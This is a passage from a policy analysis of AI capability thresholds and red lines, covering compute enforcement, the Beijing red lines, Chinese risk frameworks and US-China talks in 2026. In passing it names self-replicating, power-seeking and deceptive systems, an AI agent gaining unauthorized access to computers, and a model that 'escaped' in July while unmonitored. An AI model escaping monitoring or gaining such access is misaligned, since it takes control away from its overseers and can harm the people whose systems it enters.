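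Enforcement gets harder as the threshold falls. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals and concludes that finding hidden chips would become impossible first. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 such chips would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. If training scaled up perfectly, a site just small enough for satellites to miss could finish a banned training run of that size in little more than a day. To find such sites, inspectors would have to rely on chip sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence.

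Scholefield and colleagues combine the two approaches. A computing threshold would decide which models need an audit, and national institutes could then pause development if they found the risk unacceptable. To reach the same verdict, institutes in different countries would need a shared definition of "unacceptable", and a capability scale could supply part of it.

Scholefield and colleagues also record good reasons for doubting that tests can be relied on this heavily. Small changes in how testers phrase a question can change the score. AISI has written that evaluations cannot yet "act as a 'certification' function". Scholefield and colleagues also cite Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. This favours tiers like the specimen's, in which a pass leads to safeguards and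 further evidence rather than straight to a ban.

### Red lines

Other campaigners want governments to prohibit certain AI behaviour outright. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* in Beijing. Its five red lines concern systems that replicate or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the 24 signatories include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying.

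The scientists offered the red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, as countries did over nuclear weapons in the Cold War. Red lines suit that purpose because ministers can understand them and scientists in both Beijing and Toronto can sign them. They are much less suited to grading capabilities. The weapons line, as quoted in DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’*, is that no system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". That wording doesn't specify the baseline or how much help counts as substantial, and the same gaps make the companies' definitions hard to compare.

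A literal reading would also put some existing models over the line. The cyber line concerns what a system is able to do, and OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra describes such an ability. A government that adopted the line as written would have to withdraw Astra or argue that a version with filters is not "able" to do these things. The model's legality would then depend on whether it was graded alone or with its safeguards.

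The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN in September 2025, urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to hold all advanced AI providers "accountable to shared thresholds". It asks governments to build on companies' voluntary commitments, which would make a common scale a natural starting point. It leaves governments to make the difficult choice of red lines later, which probably made it easier for former heads of state and Nobel laureates to sign.

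A follow-up workshop did not narrow the options much. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas that participants raised, from cyberattacks and weapons to children's safety and human rights, and notes that the specific lines do not represent full consensus. Several of these areas have no counterpart in any company's thresholds. In late November 2026, weeks before the deadline, no international agreement appeared close.

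### China's own scales

China has two graded schemes that negotiators could compare with the American ones. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a safety organization in Beijing, published the first version of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets two thresholds for each hazard. A model that crosses the yellow line, an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. The red line marks intolerable risk, and under the framework developers should suspend development or deployment of a model that crosses it. The hazards include cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation, automated AI research, deception and self-replication.

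This is closer to OpenAI's High and Critical than to anything at Google DeepMind, as the example of biological weapons shows.

| Scheme | Lower step leads to | Upper step leads to | Grade given in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ASL-3 safeguards | Similar safeguards for more kinds of use | Claude Opus 4: could not rule out the lower step |
| OpenAI | High safeguards before release | A halt to development until safeguards are specified | ChatGPT agent: treated as High, as a precaution |
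| Google DeepMind | Recommended security and a safety case before release | No upper step | Gemini 3 Pro: below the only step |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Stronger safeguards and controlled release | Suspension of development or deployment | Most models tested: could not rule out the lower step |

In mid-2025, three of the four groups said they could not rule out that a model had reached the lower step. The lower steps match in their consequences and standard of proof, but Shanghai AI Laboratory's yellow line may still come earlier than OpenAI's High because the laboratory meant it as a warning. The laboratory also applied its scale to models from several developers, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not do when they publish grades. In the same round of tests, it found that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks.

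For each risk, the Chinese authors analyse the setting in which people use the model and the source of the threat, as well as the model's abilities. Their grades may therefore be harder to reproduce than the specimen's, for the same reason that Google DeepMind's harm-based levels may be.

A national standards committee published the government-backed AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and issued version 2.0 in September 2025. Version 2.0 covers loss of control and misuse for weapons, and it grades risk by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A modest model that millions of people rely on in hospitals could therefore rank above a much stronger one in a laboratory, whereas the specimen entry would rank the stronger model higher. The framework is guidance, not law, but it is a better sign of what Chinese officials might propose in a negotiation than the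 laboratory's framework is. They may well want a common scale to account for where and how widely a system is used, as Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems partly does.

### Where talks between governments stand

At a summit in California in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that the United States and China would hold government talks on AI risk. A year later, in Lima, they agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the Washington summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. They also agreed to hold a regular dialogue, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. China's foreign ministry announced the same two steps, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and scheduled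 the next discussions for November. None of these agreements, nor any other announced in 2026, sets a capability threshold.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested topics close to the hazards that the companies' capability levels cover. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he mentioned AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. In a New York speech on 10 November, he said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). That would be a step towards shared measurement, but it would not commit either country to a view of which results count as dangerous.

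The incident channel may need a threshold sooner. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in either country. Like the nuclear accident scale, such a threshold would grade events rather than models. It should be easier to agree on because officials would be judging something that had already happened. But it would work only if companies noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July.

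The leaders were still far apart on anything more binding at their third meeting of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and new American limits on chip technology hung over the meeting. The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

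China wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, but Xi's position does not amount to support for a capability scale. Trump rejects global rules altogether. A treaty would have to start between the two countries to be acceptable to Washington, and later move to the UN to be acceptable to Beijing.

The UN's AI bodies are not designed to set thresholds. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with the first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel could still help by judging whether a proposed test measures what its designers claim, much as the OECD's experts compared the evidence on toxic chemicals.

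The national AI institutes have the most relevant skills. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024. The network has run joint exercises on how to test models but has adopted no shared thresholds. It could develop the specimen's test, but because China is not a member, it could not by itself make the result acceptable to Beijing.

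The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described offers a modest way around this. American and Chinese institutes could each run the same cyber range on their own countries' models, with the same budget and number of trials, and exchange their success counts. Neither government would have to restrict a release or give the other access to an unprotected model. They would learn whether they can measure the same thing before they debate what to do with the results. But each side would have to take the other's figures largely on trust.
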